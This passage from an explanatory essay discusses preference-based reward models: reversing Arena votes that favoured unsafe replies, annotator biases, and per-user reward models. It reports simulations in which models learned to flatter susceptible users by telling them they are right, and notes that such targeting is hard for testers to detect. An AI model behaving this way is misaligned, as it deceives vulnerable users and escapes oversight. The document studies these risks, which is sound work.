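This approach shifts decisions from users to whoever writes the principles. Movva and colleagues tested a blunt version of it on Arena data by reversing up to 1,000 votes in which people had preferred an unsafe reply to a refusal. Accuracy on a safety test, where random guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. Few people would object to overruling a vote for bomb-making instructions, but a developer could use the same few lines of code to overrule a vote for a tender goodbye, which is harder to justify.

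Trained judges also have rating habits. HH-RLHF's annotators preferred direct advice to a clarifying question and gave lower ratings to responses that expressed uncertainty, which may train a model to sound more certain than it is.

### A reward model for each person

Personal reward models would avoid treating 1,000 people as if they had the same taste. Movva and colleagues tried a cautious version with Community Alignment, a dataset that records who made each choice. Annotators differed most on whether replies should use paragraphs or bullet points. Most preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. After learning from 16 of a person's conversations, a model that adjusted only this preference was only about 1% better at predicting that person's other choices.

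Adjusting more preferences would probably help more, but it would also be riskier, because a model that learns what each person rewards can learn that a particular user rewards being told he is right. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, models learned to treat susceptible users differently even without a separate reward model for each user. Personal reward models would make this easier to learn. They would also make it harder for outside testers to find, because every user would see different behaviour.

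Movva and colleagues therefore suggest letting developers choose which qualities to personalise, for example formatting but not politics. Warmth falls between the two. A developer could infer how much warmth a user wants from her late-night chats, or let her choose a setting when she isn't in the middle of a conversation. The setting would provide much less data than the chats, but it would be closer to her considered preference.
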